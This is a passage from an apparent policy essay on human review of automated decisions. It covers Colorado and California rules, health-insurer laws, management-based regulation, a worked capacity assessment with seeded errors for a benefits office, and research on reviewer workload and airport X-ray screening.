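The Act's stricter standard, "meaningful human review", applies when a person asks for a review of an adverse decision. The Colorado General Assembly's definition requires the reviewer to be trained, look at the primary evidence, have authority to change the decision, and have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its weaknesses and the main factors that produced the output. The August draft added that the reviewer should, where feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, and that senior managers must not steer the result. It also barred the use of automated decision tools to assist in the review, and according to Staney the adopted rules keep that ban. The ban probably makes each review slower, since the reviewer cannot use another system to find the relevant page.

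The review can still be cursory. In one of the draft's examples, a customer asks for a review after a shop's system refuses them a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and need not examine the underlying evidence. This seems sensible for a fixed credit-score threshold, but much less so for a system that weighs hundreds of factors, where confirming that the system worked as intended is weak evidence that its answer was right.

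People have a right to this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven considerations, none of them decisive:

- the type of review needed;
- how much harm the decision does;
- whether anyone can reverse it;
- how much the evidence would add;
- the deployer's size and capacity;
- the cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

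Under Colorado's draft rules, the deployer had to prove with specific evidence that a review was not reasonable. If the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumed that review was reasonable unless it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. The final rules also specify when a company may decline a review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

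Two of the draft's considerations, the deployer's capacity and the availability of qualified reviewers, could work against people who want a proper review. A deployer with too few reviewers could cite both as reasons to decline one, whereas a caseload limit would require it to make fewer decisions or hire more people. The burden of proof and the presumption for basic needs limit this defence, but the presumption may not cover a rejected job applicant or borrower.

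### What businesses and consumer groups objected to

The presumption in the August and October drafts applied only when the output matched the final decision. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confused correlation with causation and penalised accurate tools. A calculation supports the complaint. Suppose that a tool and a careful recruiter each make the right yes-or-no call on 95% of applicants, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), while a recruiter who copies the tool will agree every time, so a single agreement is almost no evidence of whether the recruiter copied the tool.

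The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, appears to have dropped the matching condition. This meets the objection but leaves businesses facing a broader presumption, which now seems to cover any score the recruiter saw. The Chamber also argued that the presumption removed the incentive to review. That argument looks weaker, because a documented independent review is the main way to rebut the presumption.

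Businesses also wanted more time. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties, and the securities industry group SIFMA (2026) asked for no enforcement before January 2028. The Attorney General's office instead offered to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber pointed out that this offer is not binding.

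Consumer groups had the opposite worry. In a joint comment, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed the draft as a positive step, but EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft's provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The law's structure partly supports this criticism. An employer can leave the Act's scope by proving independent review, and a deployer within its scope can still decline a later review as commercially unreasonable. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains that the 2026 Act also omits the risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care contained in Colorado's 2024 law, which was never implemented.

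The dispute is partly theoretical for now, because nobody can yet enforce the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, traces the suspension to a suit that xAI filed in April against the 2024 law. According to Staney, a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December.

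### A deadline for the company is not a limit for the reviewer

Colorado's rules give a deployer 30 days to explain an adverse decision and 15 days to answer a request for more information. If someone asks for a human review, the deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. These deadlines limit how long people wait, but not how many reviews one employee handles or how quickly she does them, and they can even make her hurry.

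One reviewer working seven hours a day has about 224 hours in a 45-day period, which contains about 32 working days. That gives her about half an hour per request if 450 arrive every 45 days, and less than eight minutes if 1,800 do. A company that cannot extend the deadline must add reviewers or shorten the reviews, and shortening them is cheaper. Only the requirement that review be meaningful limits how short the reviews can be, and it sets no minimum time.

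### California and the health insurance laws

California applies the same idea by exempting systems that have good human review. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only where a business uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out the three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The test sets no minimum review time, although a reviewer could analyse little in ten seconds. The regulations also exempt smaller businesses that handle little personal data, whereas Colorado's Act has no such exemption.

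The sponsors of California's SB 947, which the governor signed in September 2026, wanted to stop employers from disciplining or firing workers based solely on an automated system's output. Their remedy was human review with independent corroboration. Corroboration is a more concrete requirement than "meaningful" involvement because an inspector can ask what other evidence the manager found. A manager who found none would struggle to show compliance, however long she spent reviewing the output.

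Several states have written separate rules for health insurers. Under California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may decide medical necessity. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and any tool that insurers use must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial on medical grounds individually and to exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Colorado's HB 26-1139, which covers AI in coverage decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

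Cigna's reported practice would be hard to defend under Arizona's wording, because a doctor who signs off fifty denials in ten seconds has not reviewed each one individually in any ordinary sense. These laws suggest that a well-drafted principle can remove much of the "legal gray zone" that Cigna's former executive described. They work less well when a doctor opens every file for twenty seconds. She has reviewed each denial individually, so a regulator would have to argue about whether she used her judgement. California's law on insurers' decisions sets time limits, such as five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but like Colorado's deadlines, they protect patients from delay and do not set a minimum time for the doctor's review.

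### Whether a deployer can know what is enough

The main objection to principles-based duties is that they leave businesses unsure how to comply. An employer who reads Colorado's rules today cannot tell whether three minutes per candidate is "the time reasonably necessary". Businesses have raised this objection, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* asked for "objective indicators" of meaningful human involvement. The indicators it suggested were the authority to review information, to consider other factors and to reject a recommendation, so even a business group that wanted certainty did not suggest a number of minutes.

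Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that a vague standard can lead people to take either too much care or too little. A company may do more than the law requires because each extra bit of care lowers its chance of losing a case. But if the standard is vague enough, the company may take too little care because it concludes that it could lose despite a careful review or escape punishment for a careless one. Too little care seems more likely where few people complain, as Cigna expected of its patients.

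Supporters reply, with some justification, that guidance and court rulings make the standard clearer over time. After the Uber ruling, an employer in the EU knows that approval by two employees is not enough if the employer cannot show what they contributed. Under Colorado's hiring example, interviews and work samples will probably be enough, and a glance at a ranked list will not. These examples settle the easy cases at each end, but most real workloads probably lie between them.

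The reply also depends on a steady supply of cases. The Uber drivers could sue under the GDPR themselves, but only the Attorney General can enforce Colorado's Act, which gives rejected applicants no new right to sue. Companies also get 60 days to correct a violation, and a company that does so leaves no ruling for others to learn from. Colorado's courts may therefore take many years to decide how much time is reasonably necessary. Until then, an employer that wants an answer will have to time its own reviewers.

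## The case for process-based duties

A process-based duty would require that employer to time its reviewers before relying on them. A legislature can't know how long one agency's claims take to check, but an agency that decides 420 claims a day could find out within weeks. It may prefer not to, because the answer might oblige it to hire several more people. The law should therefore require the agency to measure what its reviewers can handle, keep the workload within that limit, and continue to check that the limit is right.

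Cigna's example shows the appeal of a process-based duty. Besides its lawyers' approval, the company would have needed test results showing that doctors can spot a wrong denial in 1.2 seconds, and it is hard to see how anyone could have produced those honestly.

### Regulating the plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of an organisation's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules prescribe what the organisation does, performance-based rules prescribe its results, and management-based rules require it to plan for a public goal and follow its plan. A daily cap on claims is technology-based, a minimum error-detection rate is performance-based, and a duty to work out a safe caseload is management-based.

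Their clearest example is food safety. US meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of production and find the points where they could control them. Each plant sets a limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any breach and keeps records. The plan doesn't need advance approval, but inspectors can read it and the records and take their own samples. In the benefits agency, a cap on the daily caseload would be one of these limits.

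Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to do relatively well when the regulated organisations differ a lot and the regulator cannot easily monitor their results. A single prescription could suit organisations that were alike, and the law could set a target if results were easy to measure. Human review of AI output mostly meets both conditions, since workloads vary from office to office and missed errors stay hidden. Reviews of health insurance denials meet them less well, because the cases are probably similar enough for a fixed minimum review time.

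In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply management-based regulation to AI in general. They compare it to a leash, which allows movement but protects other people only while somebody holds it firmly. Such supervision is difficult because a regulator who cannot see missed errors will also struggle to see whether an agency's plan prevents them. Meat inspectors can at least test a sample for bacteria, and AI review needs an equivalent test.

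### Green's demand for evidence before use

The legal case for human review rests on the assumption that people catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that policymakers rarely cited evidence for this assumption. None of the policies required anyone to test beforehand whether people could oversee the algorithm.

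Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people oversee algorithms poorly. Police officers in London who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often disagree with risk-assessment tools, but typically by detaining people the tools recommended releasing. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Agencies also tend to buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their employees, and then ask the same employees to find its mistakes.

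Green's second criticism is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe and then takes the blame for it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite also admitting that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard for government algorithms. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the decision is suited to one and why this particular algorithm is trustworthy. If people are to oversee it, the agency would also have to show that they can. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the practitioners who will do the job. The agency would publish its report and could not use the system until the public or an elected body, such as a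 city council, had approved it. Monitoring would continue after approval.

The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which employees overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Much of the other research concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when they are made. A benefits employee, though, can compare a claimant's payslips with the income limit. Oversight may therefore work much better in some offices than in others, which is a good reason to test it in each one.

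Requiring proof of effectiveness first also leaves the existing process in place in the meantime, and that process may be worse. Green answers that agencies can improve it in other ways. His proposal is also hard to apply to private companies, which have no council to approve their plans, although a regulator could demand the same evidence.

Part of Green's argument also counts against process-based duties. He thinks that even excellent oversight would lend legitimacy to systems that governments should not use at all. A careful workload study can't resolve that objection, because it presupposes that the system will be used.

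### A capacity assessment in one benefits office

Suppose the benefits agency has to assess its own reviewers. The figures below are illustrative, and each claim gets a yes or no.

The agency first needs claims with known answers, so two senior officers separately decide 400 old claims, taking as long as they like, and then settle their disagreements. A group of employees decides the same claims without the AI system and gets 8% wrong. The agency needs this unaided error rate to tell whether the system has improved anything. The system alone gets 5% wrong.

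A second group then decides the claims with the system's recommendations in front of them, at several speeds. The agency records d, the share of wrong recommendations they catch, and f, the share of right recommendations they mistakenly overturn. If the system is wrong on a fraction e of claims, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

| Time per claim | Wrong recommendations caught (d) | Right recommendations overturned (f) | Final decisions wrong |
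|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 5.00% |
| 1 minute | 20% | 1% | 4.95% |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 1% | 3.45% |
| 4 minutes | 80% | 1% | 1.95% |
| 6 minutes | 84% | 1% | 1.75% |

One-minute review barely reduces errors, because employees introduce nearly as many as they catch. Review reduces errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of wrong recommendations that employees catch and f is the share of right ones they overturn. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, d must be more than 19 times f, and if the supplier cuts the error rate to 1%, d must be more than 99 times f. Reviewing a very accurate system can therefore add more errors than it removes. The agency might still want review if a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful payment, so it should count the two separately.

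The agency then chooses four minutes per claim, because six would take 14 more hours of work a day and prevent less than one wrong decision. At four minutes each, a reviewer could decide 105 claims a day without breaks. The agency sets the maximum at 90 and assigns five reviewers, who decide 84 claims each. It should run the tests over whole shifts, because a reviewer's performance in the first hour is a poor guide to performance in the seventh. Airlines face the same problem when they manage pilots' fatigue. The agency should also ask the reviewers how they work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), many of the experts who oversaw an AI grading system checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

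Once the system is live, the agency adds two seeded errors a day to each reviewer's queue. The claimants are fictional, so nobody loses a payment, and the software removes the files before the agency acts on them. After 20 working days each reviewer has seen 40 seeded errors and the office has seen 200. If the true catch rate is 80%, chance alone would usually put one reviewer's monthly result anywhere between about 68% and 92%, and the office's between about 74% and 86%. A monthly result of 70% is therefore a warning sign for the office, though a careful reviewer could easily get the same result through bad luck.

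The agency decides in advance how to respond to a low catch rate. If the office's rate falls below 70%, for example, each reviewer's daily maximum drops from 90 claims to 70 while managers look for the cause. Five reviewers can then decide only 350 of the 420 claims that arrive each day, and the other 70 wait until the agency adds a sixth reviewer. Cutting the volume won't help if the cause is a new kind of error that nobody has learned to recognise. The agency must also repeat the tests when the supplier changes the system, because the catch rate was measured on the previous version.

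### Reading the indicators

The override rate is the easiest indicator to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread, because a low rate can mean either that the system is good or that the reviewer is passive. In the example, employees with four minutes per claim override about 5% of recommendations (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01), and employees with one minute override about 2%. But if the system were wrong only 1% of the time instead of 5%, employees with four minutes would also override about 2%.

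The EDPS mentions an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate could result from rubber-stamping or from careful review, since careful reviewers would agree about 95% of the time with a system that was right that often.

A high override rate doesn't prove careful review either. If the agency told its employees to override 5% of recommendations, they could comply by picking claims at random. Their override rate would match that of the careful reviewers, but wrong decisions would rise from 5% to 9.5%. Green makes a similar criticism of guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of automated decision-making. Sudden changes in the rate, or large differences between employees with similar claims, are more informative because a manager can at least use them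 to decide where to look.

Seeded errors distinguish a good system from a passive reviewer, but they may not resemble the system's own mistakes. To check for this in software testing, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing the miss rate on a system's own flaws by the miss rate on independently planted ones. If the benefits reviewers miss 20% of seeded errors but 50% of real ones, the ratio is 2.5, and the seeded test overstates how well they catch real errors. A ratio above one is quite likely when reviewers read the recommendation first, because a plausible mistake can shape how they read the file.

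To calculate the ratio, the agency needs a sample of real errors. A senior officer could recheck 400 random claims a month, including the overridden ones, and would expect to find about 20 wrong recommendations. At ten minutes per claim, this takes about 67 hours. That is a lot of time, but this is the only one of these checks that can find types of error the testers did not think to plant.

Some errors can be seen only by comparing files. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) describes a drug company whose AI tool graded the risk of manufacturing incidents. The quality team approved each grade, and each one looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results, it noticed that the tool always graded one site's incidents low or medium. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site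 did packaging, and the tool scored incidents low when it did not find the words it had learned. Giving reviewers more time per incident would probably not have helped. The benefits agency should therefore also compare refusal rates across districts and types of claimant, which is not part of any individual reviewer's caseload.

### The EDPS paper and the draft rules for medicines

The EDPS paper of September 2025 recommends many parts of this process. It asks organisations to give reviewers enough time for each task, because checking whether a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver broke the law. Training should include examples of the system's failures, since seeing them can reduce automation bias. In tasks that aren't urgent, reviewers might record their own judgement before they see the system's. The paper also describes software that keeps airport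 security screeners alert by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. The software tells screeners at once whether they spotted the threat, so these seeded errors train screeners as well as test them.

The paper accepts sampling when there are too many decisions to review individually, with heavier sampling of risky or uncertain cases. It warns that sampling reveals mistakes only after they have taken effect and does not help people whose cases are not selected. The paper is guidance and states that it does not interpret the law. It specifies no caseload or minimum review time, and it leaves organisations to decide what "sufficient" time means.

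Medicines regulators have come closer to a binding duty. *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft from PIC/S, would add a section on AI to the manufacturing rules that drug companies in the EU must follow. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on the draft jointly with the European Commission. Under the draft, a company could test an AI model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company would then have to describe that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the person might have to check every output.

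Under this approach, the company has to demonstrate that the reviewer is reliable, as it would for any other part of the production line. The draft sets no limit on reviews per hour, but a company that monitors performance properly should notice when the pace is too fast.

The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company must first measure that process. This is a sensible minimum, but a low one where people performed badly before. At the benefits agency, unaided employees got 8% of claims wrong and the system alone gets 5% wrong, so the system would pass even if nobody reviewed its output. Companies need a separate standard for what the reviewer adds.

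The text may change considerably. It drew about 1,300 comments and, according to Pharmaceutical Online, was still a draft on 4 November 2026, although the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had expected to finish it by the end of the year. The 2025 version excludes generative AI from critical manufacturing tasks, but the agency has been reconsidering this. The announcement of EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* (2026) included questions on how much human oversight generative models would still need if they had technical safeguards, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

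### Technical standards

Standards could eventually specify how to run these tests. Under the AI Act, if a provider follows an officially recognised European standard, its system is presumed to meet the matching requirement. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard on human oversight, logging and transparency. Their international counterparts, ISO and IEC, have been drafting separate guidance on human oversight. Both documents were unfinished in 2025, and most of the Act's standards still are. Even a finished European standard would mainly help providers, while deployers would still set the caseload.

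Organisations can already obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. The standard requires them to assess risks, set objectives, audit themselves and correct failures, so it is management-based in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. It doesn't specify a workload or detection rate for reviewers, so a certificate is weak evidence that they catch errors. The EDPS says standard measures of oversight performance are urgently needed.

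### Paperwork without change

Critics of process-based duties expect organisations to produce the documents and carry on as before. This has happened even where lives were at stake. One of Coglianese and Lazer's own examples is a US rule that requires companies handling dangerous chemicals to analyse the hazards and write safety procedures. BP's Texas City refinery was subject to that rule when an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found a "check the box" mentality there, with employees signing off safety requirements they had not met.

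A benefits agency could game the tests more easily. It could plant obvious errors, such as a claim with no payslips, test only its best reviewers, or tell everyone which week the tests would run. Each would produce tidy records and an impressive catch rate. Coglianese and Lazer themselves acknowledge that nobody can say precisely what "good management" is, which makes a poor plan difficult to punish.

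However, planning duties sometimes change what companies do. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared about 31,000 American factories and found that toxic releases fell further in states that required factories to plan how to prevent pollution. A separate federal law also required those factories to report their releases publicly, so outsiders could see some results. There is no such public record of the errors that human reviewers miss.

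Independent audit is one way to supply it. The EDPS wants regular external audits that cover how far reviewers rely on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether the organisation's culture lets them disagree. An audit of the benefits agency would be most useful if the auditor wrote the seeded errors and chose the days, since that would rule out the easiest ways to cheat. But an auditor whom the agency selects and pays has a reason to be lenient. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS paper sets out, suggests limiting or rotating auditors' terms to reduce this problem.

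Laux would also have organisations publish the results of their oversight tests. Claimants' groups and journalists could then ask why one agency's reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and another's catch 30%. But without independent testing, agencies that planted easier errors would look better, so publication works much better when the tests are independent. Regulators could also demand the underlying records, an approach EU rail law already takes. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1078/2012* (2012), railway companies choose their own priorities for safety monitoring but must keep enough documentation to prove that they carried it out correctly.

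Audits and publication can show that an agency reports its figures honestly, but they don't determine whether the figures are good enough. An agency could test its reviewers rigorously, publish a catch rate of 40% and leave their caseload unchanged. To prevent that, the law or a regulator would have to set a minimum catch rate, or at least require the agency to justify its choice to someone with the power to reject it.

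## Can human review capacity be measured?

Anyone who has to justify a caseload or a catch rate must first measure what reviewers can do. "Capacity" can mean the time a reviewer has for her cases, the mental effort they require, or the accuracy of her decisions, and these aren't always correlated. A reviewer with plenty of time may miss errors that a busier colleague would catch. A legal limit is supposed to protect accuracy, but a figure such as 70 cases a day is normally calculated from time alone.

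### Cases, minutes and queues

If a reviewer works 420 minutes a day and her cases take six minutes on average, she can decide at most 70 cases a day. That leaves no room for breaks, questions to a colleague or a run of hard files, so a manager might plan to fill only 70% of her time, a share known as her utilisation. At 70% she decides 49 cases a day, and an office that receives 1,000 cases a day needs 21 reviewers.

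Spare time also shortens the queue. Cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so they pile up at times even if she has enough minutes over the whole day. The simplest queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random, that the time each one takes also varies randomly, and that one reviewer deals with them in order. If u is her utilisation, the average wait before she opens a case is

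u/(1 − u) × average time per case

| Utilisation | Cases per reviewer per day | Average wait, one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 6 minutes | 29 |
| 70% | 49 | 14 minutes | 21 |
| 85% | 59.5 | 34 minutes | 17 |
| 95% | 66.5 | 114 minutes | 16 |

Raising utilisation from 70% to 95% lets each reviewer make 36% more decisions but makes the average wait about eight times as long. The wait grows increasingly fast as utilisation rises, with no threshold at 70%, so someone has to decide how long a wait is acceptable.

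The answer also depends on the size of the office. If 16 reviewers share one queue of 1,000 cases a day, each is busy 89% of the time. The average wait is still under four minutes, because somebody is nearly always about to finish. If a single reviewer were equally busy, the average wait would be 50 minutes. A law that capped utilisation at 70% for every office would therefore make large offices hire more people than they need to keep waits short.

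A more serious problem is that the model leaves out accuracy. If the reviewer with 49 cases a day cuts her time per case from six minutes to three, her utilisation falls to 35% and the average wait to under two minutes. Both look like improvements, even if she now misses most of the errors. By the same arithmetic, a doctor spending 1.2 seconds per claim, the reported pace at Cigna, could review 21,000 claims a day. The model also assumes that a reviewer works at the same speed however long the queue gets, but people under pressure often speed up.

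The six-minute figure must therefore come from a test of how review time affects the number of errors caught, like the benefits agency's trial at several speeds. An average from the agency's log would only show how fast reviewers work now, which may be too fast.

An AI system's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. This may be because some systems are better at flagging the cases they are likely to get wrong.

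All this applies to people who decide cases one at a time. Supervising several machines needs a different formula.

### Asking reviewers how hard they worked

The best-known measure of mental effort is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, a person rates six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly she thinks she performed. In the full version, she also compares all 15 pairs of factors and picks the one in each pair that added more to her workload. The number of times she picks a factor becomes its weight.

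A benefits reviewer might rate time pressure at 80, mental demand at 60, effort at 60, frustration at 40, performance at 30 and physical demand at 5. If she picks them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, in that order, her score is the weighted average, 62. There is no agreed score above which review becomes unreliable, so nobody can say whether 62 is too high. The questionnaire is more useful for comparisons, such as testing whether the same employees find a new screen layout harder than the old one.

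It would make a poor legal test even if researchers agreed on a threshold. Employees have a reason to exaggerate their workload if they want more colleagues, and a reason not to if they fear their manager. Worse, someone who approves every claim without reading it could honestly report a low workload. An agency could therefore meet a legal maximum of 60 by encouraging the nominal review that the law was meant to prevent.

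People may not notice that they have stopped paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, one participant said of being really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Several others noticed their inattention only when an output surprised them.

Researchers can measure workload without self-reports by tracking how performance changes as they add work. In *Evaluating mental workload during multitasking in simulated flight*, participants had to keep a cursor close to a moving target while doing other tasks. An alarm sounded whenever the cursor strayed too far, and the average number of alarms rose from 72 under a low load to 92 under a medium one and 116 under a high one. But an office can't easily give its reviewers a second task just to see when they start to fail.

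A less intrusive option is to look for signs of fatigue in ordinary records. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether people spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look suspicious can leave a file open without reading it. *Looks Fine to Me* also found no single behaviour that consistently marked good or bad oversight, so these signs are better for choosing whom to test than for deciding whether an office has broken the law.

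### Long watches and rare errors

The classic evidence that people get worse at monitoring during a long watch comes from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force because radar operators were missing signals. In experiments published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps and had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. In a two-hour session, they missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Later studies often found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, after about 15 minutes.

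Mackworth's task is more like monitoring than like deciding claims. The double jump lasted only an instant, so anyone whose attention lapsed could not look again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the image in a screening task stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. A benefits reviewer can likewise reread a payslip. The decrement is therefore a stronger argument for limiting how long someone watches a driverless vehicle than for limiting how long someone decides claims.

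People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a problem in both kinds of work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and US airport screeners are also prone to this effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as hard to reduce.

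*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and in 50% for the others. On a quarter of the searches, they then reported whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. These were online volunteers with little at stake, so professionals may behave differently. But if the explanation holds for them too, a longer minimum time per case would do little good, since a reviewer who is distracted for four minutes may well be distracted for six. Breaks and changes of task seem more promising.

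This matters for AI because better systems make fewer mistakes. Suppose a system is wrong on 5% of 10,000 claims and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so 100 get through. A new version is wrong on only 1%. If reviewers still caught 80% of errors, 20 would get through, but if the catch rate fell to 50% because errors had become so rare, 50 would. Even then, the new version is an improvement because fewer claimants suffer, but the review is much less productive. At four minutes per claim, reviewers spend 100 minutes for each error they catch with the old version and more than 13 hours with the new one at the 50% catch rate.

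The 50% is an assumption, because the rise in misses from 7% to 30% comes from visual search and may be larger or smaller for written claims. In work closer to AI, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data for AI systems also missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses in one of the conditions where only 10% of items were targets, because individuals there already missed more than half of them. For example, if three people each miss 60% of targets independently, a majority vote misses about 65%. Extra reviewers help more if any one of them can block a decision, as under the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches.

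Capacity also takes longer to measure when errors are rare. To distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 70% with reasonable confidence, a tester needs about 290 errors at each speed. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, those errors are spread over about 29,000 cases, which would take one reviewer about 600 days at 49 cases a day. The tester can save time by putting errors in half of the cases, but reviewers then see far more errors than they would in real work and will probably catch a larger share of them. Any law that required a minimum catch rate would therefore have to specify how common errors should be in the test.

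### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

Airport security has a numerical limit of this kind, and researchers have tested it. Under a 2015 European Commission regulation, people who screen baggage by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stay away from images for at least 10 minutes. The limit applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) amended other parts of the regulation but not this rule.

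The 20-minute limit does not come from research on X-ray screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, could trace it only to an airport security expert's belief that it came from vigilance research like Mackworth's. In a four-month test at an international airport, they randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20. They analysed the 22 screeners in the long-session group and 19 in the control group who had completed at least eight sessions. They measured detection by counting how many of the fictional threats that the airport's software inserted each screener found.

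The long-session group found 85.5% of the threats and the control group 85.7%. Within the long-session group, detection declined as the session went on only when screeners were handling many images per minute, which they did by spending less time on each. Only about 15% of images came at that pace. Afterwards, on average, 15 of the screeners said that the work became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the best session length was about 32 minutes.

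This is decent evidence that a 20-minute limit is stricter than necessary at a moderate pace, but weak evidence about a full hour. Sessions in the long group averaged 35 minutes, and screeners could stop when they felt tired, which an employer might not allow. They also worked in a quiet room away from the passengers. The researchers recommend considering 30 or 40 minutes, not 60, and only after trials at other airports.

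They also describe an earlier field study by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez, which followed screeners for up to 30 minutes. Detection held steady at a slow pace, but above 5.4 images a minute it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The share of threats missed therefore roughly doubled over the half hour, from 6% to 13%. At that pace, 20 minutes seems a sensible limit.

The largest study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), provides the least evidence about long sessions because its sessions usually lasted about 20 minutes. It covers two years of data from 1,482 screeners and 642,035 test images at a European airport. Detection fell slightly within a session, and fell faster when screeners had more images per minute. Moving screeners from the checkpoint to a quiet room raised detection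 by 1.14 percentage points, which meant nearly 9% fewer misses.

In both recent studies, time and pace mattered less than the individual screener. In the four-month trial, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as session length, pace, time of day and date combined. Airports might therefore gain more from selecting and training screeners well than from adjusting the 20-minute limit. The studies also suggest that a limit on duration should depend on pace. For example, a rule could allow 20 minutes above five images a minute and 35 minutes below that pace, but inspectors would then need to check the image log as well as the time.

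Airport studies also show why a questionnaire cannot replace an accuracy test. In a 2020 screening simulation by Buser and colleagues, screeners who worked for an hour without breaks reported more distress than those who took breaks, but detected just as many threats. In the 2023 field trial, the long-session group reported no more distress than the control group, even though its detection fell over time when screeners worked at a fast pace. A regulator who relied on reported distress would have missed this decline and worried about the simulation instead.

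### People checking AI output

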